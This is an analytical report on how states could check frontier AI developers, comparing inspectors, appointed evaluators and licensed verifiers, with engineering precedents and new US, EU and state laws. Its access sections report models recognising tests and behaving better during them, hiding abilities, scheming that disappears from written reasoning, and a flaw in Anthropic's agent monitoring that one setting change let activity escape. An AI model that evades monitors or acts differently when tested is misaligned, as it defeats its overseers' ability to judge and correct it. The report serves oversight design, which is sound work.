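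Whether this was a failure of oversight is debatable. The commissioners heard the warning in public, weighed it against other aims and overruled it, as elected officials are entitled to do. The monitor was not always right either. According to James Magazine, one of his early reports described a year of construction as on schedule, so the 2020 judgement that every schedule since 2009 had been unachievable was probably partly hindsight. He later testified that the completion dates were too uncertain to forecast reasonably, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. The dates that he and a second monitor did forecast, which ENR published, were a few months too early.

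### Checks that missed the defect

Inspectors had visited Oroville Dam in California for decades before its main spillway, a long concrete chute, broke apart on 7 February 2017. Operators reduced the flow down the chute, the lake rose, and water ran for the first time over the emergency spillway, a low concrete wall above a bare hillside. The dam itself held, but the hillside eroded so fast that the authorities ordered about 188,000 people to leave.

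The state's dam safety division inspected the site every year. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licensed the hydroelectric plant, also required an outside consultant to inspect it every five years. The inspectors looked mainly at the visible condition of the structure. In January 2018 an independent forensic team reported that cracks above the spillway's drains and heavy flows in the drains had appeared soon after construction, and that engineers had come to see both as normal. The slab was thinner over the drains, and parts of it rested on weathered rock that water could wash away. Geological records from the time described this rock, but nobody had studied them closely enough to connect the rock with the cracks.

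In 2005 three environmental groups had also warned FERC about the emergency spillway and asked it to require concrete on the hillside below. FERC's staff concluded that the spillway met the guidelines, which allowed significant damage in a rare flood. A check against the guidelines could not show that the guidelines were too lenient. The forensic team concluded that dam owners must periodically review the original design and construction in depth, because physical inspection alone is not enough. In 2021 FERC changed its rules to require a fuller assessment every ten years.

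The reviewer of a footbridge at Florida International University in Miami checked too little of the design. The state required a second firm to review the bridge, and the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, hired Louis Berger. In negotiation the fee fell from about $110,000 to $61,000, and the time from ten weeks to seven. Louis Berger modelled the finished bridge and certified the design without checking the joints between the members of the concrete truss, or the stage of construction at which the main span would stand alone.

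FIGG had overestimated the strength of one joint and underestimated the load on it. Cracks there grew after the contractor moved the span into place over a busy road on 10 March 2018. On 15 March FIGG's engineers told a meeting that the cracks were not a safety concern. FIGG had instructed a crew to tighten steel rods in the truss member at that joint, and nobody had asked an outside engineer to review the repair. The crew was tightening the rods a few hours after the meeting when the span fell and killed six people.

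The National Transportation Safety Board named FIGG's calculation errors as the cause and the inadequate review as a contributing factor. It also found that Louis Berger lacked the state's qualification for this type of work. A better-qualified firm might still have missed the error under the same terms, because the agreed work did not cover the joint. Some 45 years earlier, Merrison's committee had recommended an independent check of the contractor's method for erecting a bridge.

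### A regulator that relied on the manufacturer's staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA delegated approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. Boeing presented MCAS as an extension of an existing system. The software acted on data from a single sensor, and in 2016 Boeing made it much more powerful. The US transport department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not learn of the change.

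False sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing left it unchanged. The agency had the power to ground the aircraft but let it fly while Boeing worked on a fix.

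Delegation is defensible because the FAA has too few engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and flying became very safe while it delegated much of the work. Its mistake on the 737 MAX was to let Boeing check a part that badly needed outside review, after relying on Boeing to identify which parts were new. A 2020 law gave the FAA a say in which of a manufacturer's employees act on its behalf, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own evaluations would similarly need to know enough about the models to choose which results to check itself.

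### How each failure could have been noticed early

The inquiries found early signs of most of these failures in documents people already had. For example, House of Representatives investigators published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did the FAA's work reported undue pressure. The last column of the table lists what an official might look for at an AI developer.

| Kind of failure | Case | Early sign | Equivalent at an AI developer |
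|---|---|---|---|
| Warning without authority | Crossrail; arguably Vogtle | The checker's warnings do not appear in papers for the people who decide | The record of a release decision omits an evaluator's objection |
| Scope too narrow | Florida bridge | The fee and the time shrink, and the agreed work omits the joints and construction stages | Tests are dropped to meet a launch date, or internal use is excluded |
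| Unqualified checker | Florida bridge | The firm lacks the state's qualification for this class of bridge | The evaluators have never tested a comparable model |
| Inspection without re-examining the design | Oroville | Inspectors record the same cracks and repairs for years, and nobody explains the cause | The developer patches the same kind of incident repeatedly |
| Delegation to the party being checked | 737 MAX | Staff who act for the regulator report pressure, and the regulator learns of design changes late or not at all | Officials rely on test results that they cannot reproduce |

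SecureBio's shortened test of Astra fits the second row. But none of these signs proves that a check is failing, because inquiries study projects that went wrong, and many sound projects probably also had a cheap review or a survey response that expressed worry. The signs are more useful for deciding where to look harder than for justifying a halt to work.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

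An engineer checks a bridge against a code that sets out the loads it must carry and how to calculate the strength of each part. Frontier AI has no such code. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, find no settled science of assessment. Models reach the top scores on standard tests, so the tests can no longer be used to distinguish between them, and evaluators often leave out how uncertain their results are. UK AISI can report that a model took over a simulated network in every completed run, but no code sets a limit on how often a model may succeed.

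This difference partly reflects the age of the field. Frontier AI today is more like box-girder bridge building in 1970, before the collapses led to stricter rules, than like modern bridge building.

A more lasting difference is that a developer can change a model's instructions, tools and safeguards in an afternoon, while a bridge stays much the same for years. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The 737 MAX is the closest precedent among the five cases, because Boeing strengthened the software after engineers had begun to assess it. An AI regulator could borrow the British rule that a deviation cancels a bridge's approval in principle, but it would have to define which changes matter so that minor updates don't each need a new approval. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and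 that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

Unlike a concrete sample, an AI model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a partial precedent, because their software recognised the official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only then. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring emissions on the road. An AI checker could similarly study how a model behaves in ordinary use, if the developer shared its logs. But Volkswagen's software contained instructions that investigators could find, whereas a model could learn to do the same in training without anyone intending it, and without any such instructions.

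AI checkers also cannot use one of the best engineering methods, redoing the calculations from scratch. A Category 3 checker can build a separate computer model of a bridge for a tiny fraction of the bridge's cost. A second frontier model would cost about as much to train as the first, and it would not show how the first behaves. Studying the design would also help less than it would have at Oroville, because nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its training code and data. The AI checker therefore has to test the model itself.

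### Whether checking takes the same skill as building

Many firms can check a bridge, but few can evaluate a frontier model. Nguyen and colleagues write that the scarcest resource of all is people who can test frontier capabilities in a scientifically valid way, and that these people are increasingly concentrated in the private sector. The shortage is much worse if auditing a frontier model takes the same skill as building one.

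There is a good argument that checking frontier AI takes the same expertise as building it. A model's performance depends on how someone instructs it, which tools they give it and whether they train it further for the task. An evaluator who does this badly will get a weak performance and may wrongly conclude that the model is harmless. The people best at getting a strong performance train models for a living. Likewise, someone who has never run a large training project may not recognise a flaw in one. If so, a government would have to recruit from the few companies it wants to check, which pay far more than it does.

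Finding a flaw can be much easier than designing a system without one. The designer of the Miami bridge had to get every joint right, but the reviewer only had to find one that was wrong. A reviewer did not need to be able to design an airliner to ask what MCAS would do if its sensor failed. The METR staff member who found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents had not built that system.

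The reply holds for some findings but not others. One successful attack proves that a monitor can be evaded, whatever the attacker's skill. But to conclude that a model cannot help someone build a weapon, an evaluator has to rule out that a more skilled person would have succeeded, which takes skill close to the developer's. A weak evaluator's failure is therefore very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, so officials should be most demanding about an evaluator's skill when the result is reassuring.

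Much of an inspection also needs other kinds of expertise. Checking whether staff followed up a monitor's alerts, for example, requires access to records and some persistence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia when none has enough expertise in evaluation, safety, security and governance on its own. A government therefore needs some people who could work on a frontier model, but the rest of the team can have other skills.

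Auditors need more than skill to reach the strongest conclusions. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and judge that the top two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

### What carries over from engineering

The way checks are organised carries over to AI better than the technical methods do, because it depends less on what is being checked. A ministry needs to decide how it will respond to a warning about a model before it receives one, which Crossrail's sponsors had not done. If the developer can cut the evaluator's time and budget, as the designer did in Miami, the evaluator may never examine the part that fails. When something goes wrong, someone else also needs to review the repair, because the people who made the mistake may misjudge that too.

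A lasting certificate is a poor fit for AI systems, which change often. Nguyen and colleagues would instead certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and would label early results provisional. This suits changing systems better, but Oroville shows the weakness of relying on process. Inspectors visited the dam regularly for decades, and the spillway slab still rested on weathered rock. Similarly, a developer could follow its monitoring procedure perfectly while using a monitor that misses most attacks. Outsiders would still have to test the monitor periodically by attacking it, and re-examine the assumptions on which the developer first judged the model safe.

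## Choosing who does the checking

A government can employ its own inspectors, appoint an outside evaluator to each developer, license private firms for developers to hire, or rely on evaluators whom developers invite in. Advocates of these options agree that someone outside the company should check developers, but they disagree about who has the skill to do it, who should choose the checker, and how much power officials should gain over a few important companies.

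### Government inspectors

Large American banks and nuclear power stations operate under *continuous supervision*. Officials follow each company throughout the year instead of visiting on fixed dates, and they can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors have offices at the power stations. British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices, so continuous supervision does not require officials to be on site.

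Bank supervisors spend most of their time reading reports, some of which arrive daily. They first ask whether the bank has a sound way of finding and limiting its own risks. They look into the underlying data when a question is especially important or an answer seems misleading. At an AI developer, a similar team might read the company's regular monitoring reports and try to reproduce a surprising test result itself.

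In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Peter Wills argued for supervisors who could prohibit, delay or undo the deployment of a model, or order changes to it. Advocates of supervision argue that a company can learn to satisfy fixed reporting requirements without becoming safer, but cannot prepare for unexpected questions. They also expect the worst dangers to arise during development, when checks tied to releases would miss them. Supervision is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents would be very harmful and there are few companies to watch. Frontier AI probably meets both conditions.

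Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would also start with government examiners, partly because it sees no healthy market of private ones. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* covers developers that have spent at least $100m on training in the past year and have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations. Government teams would test the models, and a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's would examine the company's safety practices. Each can catch failures the other would miss. The testers can find that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing about it, and the examiners can find out if the company never ran the test.

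ARI distinguishes checking whether a developer follows its safety framework from judging whether the framework is good enough. Most frameworks are vague enough that a developer could comply with its own and still be unsafe. ARI would eventually let private firms help check compliance, but never help judge the frameworks themselves, because that judgement shapes what the law will require next. This is a good reason for a state to keep some inspectors in government, whatever else it does.

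The main objection is that governments cannot hire people with the necessary skills. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in September 2026 that the US government lacks the talent and expertise for this work. ARI proposes dedicated funding and special hiring powers, such as those of a national laboratory, which can pay more than an ordinary department. It thinks the government could sustain deep expertise but probably could not examine every developer in every area of risk all the time. UK AISI, which tests frontier models from inside a ministry, is some evidence for ARI's view. But it is known for evaluation, and nobody has yet shown that a government can staff full inspections of AI developers.

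Inspectors give thieves another route to a developer's secrets. The usual reply is that inspectors should do the most sensitive work in the developer's offices and never take away a copy of the model. Politicians may also load the supervisor with unrelated duties, such as policing discrimination, until it neglects catastrophic risks. Giving those duties to other regulators would help, if politicians were willing. Teams that each know one company well may overlook a danger that several companies share, as bank supervisors did before the 2008 financial crisis. Bank supervisors now examine the same question at several banks at once, and AI supervisors could do the same with developers.

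### An outside evaluator appointed by the state

A state could appoint a monitor for each AI developer, as Georgia's Public Service Commission did at Vogtle. The evaluators would remain employees of an outside organisation, but the state would choose them, secure their access and receive their reports.

Leicht proposes a similar arrangement for the United States. Small teams from outside organisations would work permanently inside the developers. They could read internal messages, look through logs, question executives and contact the government directly. After an incident, officials could send in a team to investigate. He complains that when a developer invited evaluators to investigate an incident, they got six days and then had to explain in public how much they had not been allowed to do.

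He prefers outsiders to officials because they already have the skills, and because the developers' safety staff know them and would talk to them more freely than to a team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. Outsiders could also work for whichever department ends up in charge of AI, whereas expertise built inside one department might be wasted if another is put in charge. He also thinks embedding is too intrusive for government to do directly. He compares it to the Chinese Communist Party's practice of placing officials in companies, and wants a layer of separation between political leaders and the people with deep access.

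Leicht would like Congress to write this into law but doubts it will act in time. As a stopgap, the White House would tell developers what it wants. He expects them to comply because OpenAI and Anthropic would not risk their planned stock market listings by suing. He concedes that governing this way is "not precisely constitutional". Later, the government could contract with the evaluators, or industry could set up a self-regulatory body that agrees on standards and names approved evaluators. He reports that many observers expect such a body to be weak if it is formed at all.

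One objection is that these evaluators could not stop anything. Leicht replies that they exist to inform the government, which still makes each decision. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on the administration of the day. Crossrail's sponsors were also well warned and did little. A White House that wanted a model released could ignore a warning delivered by telephone without anyone outside finding out. Leicht accepts this risk because he thinks the alternative, at least for now, is a government that knows almost nothing.

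The scheme would also depend on very few organisations. Leicht considers METR the closest to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo Research some way behind and others covering only parts of it. He agrees that one organisation is not enough, and hopes official backing would help evaluators recruit and grow. This seems plausible, since researchers may prefer a job with real influence, but growth would take time.

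### Licensed private verifiers

An *independent verification organisation* (IVO) is a private body that the state licenses to check whether developers' AI systems achieve safety outcomes the state sets. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a market in which IVOs compete to do this checking. Developers would hire an IVO because passing would give them customers' trust and a clearer legal position. Fathom insists that IVOs must test the models with their own tools, as a laboratory crash-tests a car, rather than audit a company's paperwork.

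Dean Ball gives a detailed version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he wrote as a fellow at Fathom. He drew on *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which private regulators compete for clients and companies can switch between them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies such regulators would oversee.

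Under Ball's scheme, a government commission licenses several private bodies, and a developer may opt in to yearly audits by one of them. In return, people harmed when a user misuses the developer's model cannot sue the developer in *tort*, the branch of law that covers injury and damage. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also remains liable for harm from its own use of a model, so the protection would probably not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an internal OpenAI test. Unlike Fathom, Ball would have the private bodies write the technical standards.

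His strongest argument is that nobody yet knows how to govern frontier AI well. A single agency would impose one method on everyone, while several private bodies could try different ones. He also expects AI to change the work, for instance by writing new tests automatically or monitoring a company's systems around the clock. He thinks small private organisations would adopt such tools faster than a government would.

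Competition also gives developers a reason to seek out the most lenient regulator. Under Ball's proposal, the commission can revoke that regulator's licence, and every developer it certified then loses its protection at once. Suppose companies A and B both use a lenient regulator, and B's model causes a disaster. If the commission revokes the regulator's licence, A also becomes open to lawsuits, so A has a reason to avoid choosing that regulator.

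The power to revoke a regulator's licence should deter gross negligence, but Ball calls it a blunt instrument and intends it for serious misconduct. It would do little about a regulator that was only slightly more lenient than its rivals. A government might also hesitate to use it if most of the industry had chosen the same regulator, since revoking the licence would punish careful companies along with careless ones.

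Another objection is that victims would lose the right to sue under the scheme. Ball replies that people cannot sue a telephone company when a fraudster uses its lines, and that if developers had no protection from lawsuits, juries with no technical expertise would set the standards for AI. He is open to a weaker version, in which the protection covers only property damage below some figure, such as $500m, or a court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim shows otherwise. ARI would give developers no protection for passing an examination. It would shield IVOs from liability only while the government examines the same developers, and would end that protection once the public depends on the IVOs' work.

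Whether developers can refuse to take part matters more than any of this. Ball's scheme is voluntary, but Fathom now argues that participation should be compulsory for catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. Fathom acknowledges that competition between IVOs fits the voluntary part better. A developer that volunteers wants a result that customers will believe, so it has a reason to pay for a strict IVO, while a developer that has to take part may just want to pass and so choose a lenient one.

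Brundage and colleagues also favour private auditors, whom they expect to be more agile than government, but they give more attention to overseeing the auditors. They want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accountants of American listed companies. The government would have the final say on its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Even without a law, developers would have reasons to accept audits if governments required them for the AI they buy and clarified which AI risks insurers cover.

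ARI's plan shows how a state could bring in IVOs without depending on them. In the first phase, government examiners do all the examinations. In the second, each developer also hires an accredited IVO for each area of risk, so two teams examine the same thing. In the third, two IVOs do the work, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government, and the regulator investigates any marked difference between their findings. A second opinion makes a lenient IVO easier to notice, as with Britain's separate design checks for major bridges. Officials still do some of the examinations in every phase, because otherwise they would lose the ability to judge the IVOs' work.

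### Evaluators whom developers invite

Developers can give evaluators access without a law requiring it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. This is the quickest way to begin, and it lets evaluators practice inspecting a frontier developer before anyone writes rules for inspections. A company may also show more to evaluators it trusts than to officials who could punish it.

The weakness of voluntary evaluation is that the developer sets the terms. Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluators publish. A developer can also end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, which may be when outside scrutiny is most needed. Expelling evaluators could damage a company's reputation, but only if the public knows they were there and why they left, and a company could instead decline to invite them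 back. Evaluators who want another invitation also have a reason to be lenient. Leicht expects them to become more willing to challenge developers once the government requires the evaluation.

### How the forms compare

The table describes the situation in late 2026. Some entries are judgements, because no state has yet run the first three forms at full scale for frontier AI.

| | Government inspectors | State-appointed evaluator | Licensed IVO | Invited evaluator |
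|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Depends on public pay and hiring | High, in very few organisations | Mostly untested | High, in very few organisations |
| Speed of starting | Slow, unless a team already exists | Fast, if developers cooperate | Slow, because licensing comes first | Immediate |
| Classified information | Direct, for staff with clearance | Possible under a government contract | Only if the government clears the firm | Only if the government arranges it |
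| Legal accountability | To courts and the legislature | To the state under contract, while officials answer for decisions | Through the licence, and in court if the law allows | To the developer, under a private agreement |
| Concentration of power | In the government | In the government, with an outside body in between | Spread among firms, but developers may choose them | In the developer |

Government teams, IVOs and nonprofits would differ less in skill than advocates suggest, because they would all recruit from the same small group of people. Licensing ten IVOs therefore does not create ten competent teams. A state can change how much these people earn and whom they report to, but it can do little to increase their number in the short run.

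Private bodies may well adapt faster once they exist, as Ball argues, but a state has to decide which ones to license before they can start. California has given itself until 2028 just to write the licensing criteria. A government that needs information next month has to use people who already know how to do the work, in practice outside evaluators or an existing public institute.

Some checks require secret information that only governments have. For example, judging whether a model has given accurate advice on building a nuclear weapon may require classified knowledge of weapon design. Leicht suggests giving some evaluators more freedom to handle national security matters by turning them into federally funded research centres, which are private organisations that work closely with the US government. The NSA also has some capacity to test models. Whatever kind of body a state chooses for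 its other checks, it will probably need a few people with security clearances for these.

Opponents of government inspection worry most that an official who can enter a company at any time and delay its products could use this power to punish a political enemy or help a rival firm. Leicht fears that giving national security agencies too large a role would put AI beyond democratic control. ARI replies that the American government already uses this power without rules, since the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of models on unspecified criteria. A statute could limit this power. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order to stop work would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the regime would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

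ARI has the stronger argument where officials already intervene informally. In countries where they do not, a new inspectorate would add to the government's power, and its critics would have a better case for private checkers. But private checkers do not remove the problem, because if one evaluator inspects every developer, its mistakes and sympathies affect the whole industry, and voters cannot replace it.

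### The laws that create private checks

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Each developer picks its own independent third-party auditor, and the audits take place every year from 1 January 2028. They apply to frontier developers that had revenue of more than $500m in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. For any company large enough to need an audit, $3m is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue, so the penalty for a single violation is a weak deterrent.

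The Illinois audit could still cover more than a test before release. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) says a developer's safety framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, so an auditor who checks compliance with the framework has a reason to ask about those risks. The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* does not count giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation as deployment, so developers can hand over a model early without triggering the duties that come with deployment.

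Two California laws that took their final form on 9 September 2026 regulate auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire one. AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The law sets no schedule for audits and does not say who should pick the auditor.

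Registration is weak evidence of an auditor's competence. An auditor must describe its methods and the standards it uses, but the law does not require the state to test its skill first. The reporting rules are more useful because they require an auditor to disclose anything within the scope of the audit that it did not assess, and any important gap in its access. A developer that withheld records would therefore find it harder to present the result as clean. The Government Operations Agency, which runs the register, can remove an auditor for breaking the rules after giving it a chance to respond.

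SB 813 creates a higher status for some auditors, that of independent verification organization (IVO). By 1 January 2028, the same agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs, including technical expertise and independence, and procedures for suspending them. Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, but the law sets no timetable for auditing developers. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire an IVO. A developer that wants one chooses it and may pay it, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

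The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source, but the final law is much weaker than the model that inspired it. An early version would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, and a later one would have made courts presume that they had taken reasonable care. The enacted version only makes an audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit. This preserves victims' rights but removes the main reason Ball gave developers to volunteer.

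The state's role in setting standards also shrank. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems. The enacted law requires the agency to set criteria for IVOs, but not to decide how safe a model must be. Applicants propose their own tests and measures. California has therefore adopted the IVO model's name and licensing, but not the government-set outcomes that Fathom considers essential.

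Other states have not gone as far. According to Fathom, Virginia ordered a study of IVOs in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May.

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a more ambitious proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act. Fathom reports that CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, would license IVOs to oversee frontier models for catastrophic risk continuously rather than once a year. An IVO that found a violation or an imminent threat could not halt anything itself but would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court for penalties or an order to stop. The draft later became H.R. 9925 and was reworked in November 2026, so the roles in the June draft may change again.

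The developers want different things from such a law. Fathom says that Anthropic would let the government block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role, let developers retain their own auditors, and have the federal testing centre set the audit method but not the required level of safety. An auditor could therefore follow the approved method and still have no official standard for failing a model.

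### Which form suits which state

A state that hosts five frontier developers should make government inspectors the permanent core of its oversight system. The state has legal authority over the companies' offices, staff and records, and five companies are few enough to supervise closely. At the Federal Reserve's 2014 ratio, it would need 75 to 100 people. Hiring that many from so small a field would be difficult, but a public body of that size is feasible. These inspectors should keep responsibility for judging whether a safety framework is good enough and for running any tests that need classified information.

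Hiring them will take time, so the state should meanwhile appoint outside evaluators to each developer, from at least two organisations if possible. A law or contract should specify what the evaluators can access and who receives their reports. Once several good IVOs exist, they could take over routine compliance checks. Two would examine each developer, and the state should assign at least one of them. Evaluators invited by the companies are also welcome, but the state should not count their work as its own check.

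If the government cannot pay enough to hire inspectors, or voters do not trust it with such powers, appointed evaluators become the better long-term choice. The state would still need a small technical team of its own to choose them and question their findings.

A state that hosts no frontier developer cannot easily use inspectors, because the people, records and unreleased models are abroad. But it can refuse to buy a model or let it into the market unless a body it trusts has approved the developer's work. Licensed IVOs suit this state best. Ball argues that private bodies can work across borders more easily than governments, and several countries could accept the same IVO so that developers do not face a separate inspection for each one.

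This works only if the developer wants the customers. A large market such as the EU can probably insist, but a developer may choose not to sell in a small country that acts alone. Small countries would do better to agree on and jointly publish common terms, including the right to see the full report rather than just a summary. They should also expect the host government to interfere at times, as the White House did with UK AISI's access in September 2026. With a few engineers of their own, small countries could test publicly available models in the meantime and tell a careful IVO report from a careless one.

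## Getting the legal power and the access

Once a government has chosen who will check a developer's models, it has to secure access for them. It can ask the developer to cooperate or pass a law requiring it to. Nearly all outside access to unreleased models so far has been voluntary. Officials who negotiate access or draft such a law need to know which kind of access is needed to answer each question.

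### What each kind of access can show

The kinds of access can be roughly ordered from what any customer can see to what an employee can see. The most limited is the *public interface*, the website or programming connection that customers use. An official can test a released model there without anyone's permission, and find out whether it refuses a dangerous request or whether a known trick gets around the refusal. But the official cannot tell whether the model refused because it didn't know the answer or had learned to decline, or whether a separate filter blocked the request. The developer can also close the account of anyone whose requests look like an attack.

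With access to a *pre-release model*, a tester can run the same tests while the developer can still postpone the launch or add safeguards. The tester has to trust that this is the version the developer means to release, and the results may no longer hold if the developer changes the model after the test.

To find out what a model can do, a tester needs a version with *safeguards reduced*, which means the developer has switched off its filters or supplied a model that wasn't trained to refuse. UK AISI tested OpenAI's models on its simulated network with the safeguards off. Such a test cannot show how well the safeguards work, so the tester also needs the ordinary version. A model might also hide an ability during a test, and Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which models did so.

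Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, can bring out an ability that ordinary instructions do not. If a few hundred examples take a model from poor to expert performance, it probably had most of the ability already. Fine-tuning also shows how easily someone who stole the model could undo its training to refuse harmful requests. But if fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability, the reason may be poor examples or too little computing time.

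A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and its *activations* are the values it computes while processing a request. With access to both, a tester can look for internal signs that the model has recognised a test, suppress them, and see whether it then behaves worse. When Anthropic suppressed such signs in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Nobody can yet read activations well enough to conclude that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive. The tester does not need a copy of the weights for this work, because the developer can run the tester's code on its own machines.

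*Training and agent logs* show how a model came to behave as it does and what it has done while carrying out tasks. Charnock and colleagues report that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned that it might be under test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. Scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another aim, can also increase during training and then disappear from the model's written reasoning. A tester who saw only the finished model would miss it. But the developer usually picks which logs to hand over. METR and Redwood Research, another American nonprofit, had to ask OpenAI for a fuller set when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

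*Staff and documents* show how the company makes decisions. Incident reports and board minutes can reveal whether executives knew of a problem before a release, and engineers can explain unwritten habits, such as which alerts they routinely ignore. But these sources are the company's own account of itself, and employees may hold back because they fear for their jobs. A checker therefore has to compare what people say with the logs and tests.

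*Presence on the premises* lets inspectors test the systems the company actually runs. METR's staff member at Anthropic found that the monitoring covered only agent activity that the company's software labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting removed the label, which let the activity escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A copy of the system built for remote testers might not have contained the flaw. Inspectors on the premises can still examine only the systems they know about.

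A higher level of access does not automatically include the lower ones. Even inside OpenAI's offices, METR and Redwood could not query the model involved in the attack or directly inspect the infrastructure data. An access agreement therefore has to list each kind of access separately.

### Access by agreement

In August 2024 CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. No statute required either company to sign. The British government signed memorandums of understanding with the same two companies in 2025, but these are not legally binding, and UK AISI has no statutory right to see a model.

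The deepest access so far has come from agreements with developers, such as METR's with Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR's staff would get "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

A developer can end an agreement when it chooses. A third party can also disrupt one, as the White House did when it asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission a one-off assessment when they expect a good result.

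One-off visits also leave repairs unchecked. In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood tested an older version of OpenAI's internal monitoring and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI told METR that it had patched the ones that affected the live system, but METR had not checked that claim, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

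A government that buys a developer's models can strengthen an access agreement by writing it into the purchase contract. The developer would then lose the government's business, and perhaps owe damages, if it refused access. The contract gives little protection if the government needs the models more than the developer needs the sale.

The US executive order of June 2026, EO 14409, keeps the voluntary approach but adds a procedure, which the Federation of American Scientists explains in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). National security officials set a classified threshold for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to any model above the threshold before they release it to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

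Thirty days contain about 21 working days, just enough for an evaluation that needs 20. But 30 days is the maximum, so an agency may get less. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, and the developer could have used the model internally for months before the period began. A model that is dangerous only in biology would not meet a cyber threshold.

The Federation of American Scientists objects mainly to the role of the NSA's director, who both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Because the standard is classified, few outside experts could catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. The proposal would probably improve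 the tests, but developers could still decline to take part.

### Compulsory access in the European Union

Two articles of the EU's AI Act require developers of general-purpose models to cooperate. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand the documentation the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information the Commission wants and set a deadline. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission sends the request.

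On 24 August 2026 the Commission made its first binding requests for information, which developers had to answer. It can fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers. This gives developers a reason to be accurate, but the Commission still needs a way to find out whether an answer is wrong.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself. The office can do so when the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must first consult the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission can then require access to the model through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code.

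The Commission may appoint independent experts, from the scientific panel or elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. This lets the AI Office use skills it does not have in-house. The experts must have the right technical expertise and be independent of any AI provider, so an evaluator that earns fees from developers could have trouble qualifying.

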